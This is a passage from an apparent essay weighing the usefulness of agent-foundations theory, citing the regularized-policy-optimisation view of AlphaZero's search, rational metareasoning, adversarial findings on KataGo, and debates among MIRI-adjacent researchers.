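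We learn even less about the evaluator from the guarantee. In a game that always ends, a search without a time limit eventually fills the tree with real results and no longer needs a value network. KataGo failed in all five test positions, even with a billion visits, but this is compatible with a guarantee that it would eventually find the right move. The worst-case result does explain why we shouldn't expect extra search to fix a network's blind spots quickly.

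### AlphaZero's rule as an optimisation

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* is a better advertisement for theory. In the optimisation problem that AlphaZero's visit counts approximately solve, let $y(a)$ be the share of visits given to move $a$. The best shares maximise

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)} .$$

The second sum is the penalty for departing from the priors. Adding a little to $y(a)$ raises the total at the rate

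$$Q(a) + \lambda\,\frac{P(a)}{y(a)} .$$

To avoid dividing by zero, the analysis adds one visit to every move, so $y(a) = (1+N(a))/(|A|+N)$. Substituting this and the penalty weight $\lambda = c\sqrt{N}/(|A|+N)$ gives

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)},$$

which is AlphaZero's selection score. Each simulation therefore goes to the move where extra visits would improve the total fastest. DeepMind's engineers had written the rule by hand, without using the research on policy optimisation that produced this formula.

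Visits come in whole numbers, so the match is rough at first. If the best shares stay fixed, no move's actual share differs from its best share by more than

$$\frac{|A|-1}{|A|+N}.$$

With 18 possible actions, as in some Atari games, this limit is 0.74 after 5 simulations, 0.25 after 50 and 0.02 after 800. After 5 simulations, at least 13 of the 18 actions have no visits, so the raw counts give them a training target of zero however good they are. The theory therefore suggests that AlphaZero's method should work badly when there are few simulations relative to the number of actions, and that using the exact solution should help.

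The researchers tested this by changing a scaled-down MuZero to search, act and learn with the exact solution instead of visit counts. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, the changed program learned faster and scored much higher with 5 simulations per move. The original caught up at about 24 simulations, and at 50 the two performed similarly. With 5 simulations, most of the improvement came from the better training targets. With 50, it came from using the exact solution inside the search, perhaps because positions deep in the tree still get few visits. The pattern was similar for a simulated running robot with 30 effective actions.

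This theory made a real system easier to predict. It explained a weakness, showed where to expect it and suggested a repair that worked. An outsider can also use the theory to estimate how changing $c$, the priors or the number of simulations would affect the visit counts, at least while the values stay the same.

But the formula takes $Q$ as given, so if the network overrates a position, the theory describes the best way to act on a wrong value. The repair might even make some mistakes more harmful. A newly found position with a high value changes the exact solution at once, whereas visit counts take many more simulations to respond. The paper presents this as an advantage, but when the high value is an error, the delay gives the search time to find a refutation. The paper didn't test the repair against an opponent looking for such errors.

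### Deciding whether to think more

Rational metareasoning is closer in spirit to MIRI's programme, because it describes how an agent with limited computing power should use it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it around 1990. They treated each step of a calculation as an action with a benefit and a cost. The benefit is the chance that the step will lead to a better final choice. If $Q_c(a)$ is the estimate for move $a$ after computation $c$, the value of that computation is

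$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a Q_c(a)\Big] - \max_a Q(a) - \mathrm{cost}(c).$$

The program runs the computation with the highest value and stops when none is above zero.

Suppose move A has an estimate of 0.30 and move B has 0.20. One more simulation of either move will raise or lower its estimate, with equal chances:

| Move to simulate | New estimate | Best estimate afterwards, on average | Benefit |
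|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 or 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 or −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Simulating A is pointless, because the program will play A whatever the result. Simulating B is worthwhile if the computing time is worth less than 0.10, since the simulation has a 50% chance of revealing a better move. If the moves had equal priors and visit counts, AlphaZero's selection rule would choose A to simulate, because A has the higher average.

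In 2012, Nicholas Hay, Russell and two colleagues used this idea to criticise the slot-machine approach to tree search. A gambler loses money on every bad machine, but a program loses nothing extra by simulating a bad move instead of a good one, because only the move it finally plays matters. The researchers derived approximate rules from the theory and reported that these did better than slot-machine rules in Go.

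The program needs approximations because judging computations one at a time can fail. Suppose A stays at 0.30, and each simulation moves B's estimate up or down by 0.08 from 0.20. One simulation can't lift B above A, so it has no benefit and the program stops. Two simulations would raise B to 0.36 a quarter of the time, for an average benefit of 0.015, which would justify running them if the time each one takes is valued at 0.005. To find this out, the program has to plan sequences of computations, which also takes time.

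The theory explains why a program should move at once when it has only one legal move, and would help an outsider predict what a program that followed the theory would do. It helps less with AlphaZero, which ran a fixed 800 simulations per move in training, whether or not they could change the choice of move.

Metareasoning is at least useful in requiring an estimate of how much the evaluator's ratings are likely to change. The formula doesn't provide that estimate, so the program needs a model of the network's errors. In the cyclic attacks, KataGo's network often rated its chances above 99 per cent until just before it lost the ring. An error model fitted to ordinary games would probably predict that more search would change nothing, and the program would stop searching when it needed to continue for much longer.

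### What experiments added

All three bodies of theory treat the evaluator's numbers as inputs. Almost everything the earlier sections report about where those numbers go wrong came from experiments on trained networks. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by training an opponent against it, and Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela by changing its internal numbers. Theorems about search would not have led them to examine rings of stones or one attention head in layer 12.

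However, the experimental results may not carry over to other systems. A new version of KataGo needs a new adversary, and even within one Leela network, Cruz found that different types of puzzle relied on different heads. The formula for visit shares, by contrast, applies whichever network supplies the priors and values. This generality and a successful repair to MuZero are fair arguments for theory.

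This is only weak support for highly reliable agent design itself, because none of these theorems came from MIRI's programme. A better example for the deconfusion case is the definition of a learned optimiser, from a paper co-written by MIRI researchers. The definition isn't exact, but people studying Leela can use it to see what they would still have to find, namely an internal objective that the network uses to compare its options. Shah's argument is compatible with this kind of work, since he is more hopeful about concepts that apply directly to machine-learning systems.

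The search code, whose structure Flint's "Search versus design" would count as an advantage, gives the ground-up case some support, but the networks give it none. Neither gives the prediction case much support. Statistical mechanics works because a few averages describe most of what matters about a gas. Nobody has shown that the same is true of a chess or Go network, where changing one or two pawns or stones on the board can reverse the correct evaluation.

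Board games are also a slightly unfair test because their fixed rules, clear goals and sharp boundary between the player and the world leave out most of the problems that MIRI wanted to solve. A theory of agents that reason about themselves might be useless for KataGo but still matter for a language agent that edits its own instructions.

### Changes of mind

MIRI has since moved away from this research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that MIRI had become more pessimistic about getting significant results in time, which is a judgement about speed as much as about whether a good theory exists.

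Others kept working on a theory of agency. Alex_Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes a search for mathematical objects that capture what agents are, and finds it hard to think of experiments relevant to the current stage. In the longest reply, an anonymous commenter objects that theories can be tested on both people and current AI models, and argues that only evidence can separate the few elegant theories that describe the world from the many that don't. Another commenter, aysja, answers that Turing machines, information theory and much of Galileo's physics began with this kind of abstract thinking.

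Alex_Altair replied that the aim is a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but that none is ready to check yet. The work had taken a little over three years so far, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. In one early test, Cole Wyeth predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at a prediction task based on Solomonoff induction, and he reported that they apparently did. This is a small example of the kind of application that Dewey had found missing, though Wyeth called the connection very loose.

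Richard Ngo's change of view was the clearest. He had introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for the belief, which he doubted, that rationality has a neat theory like those in physics. In 2020 he still wanted this research to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. In a comment on Altair's post, he wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. He also thought that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. His comment doesn't cite a new result about a working AI system as the reason for the change.
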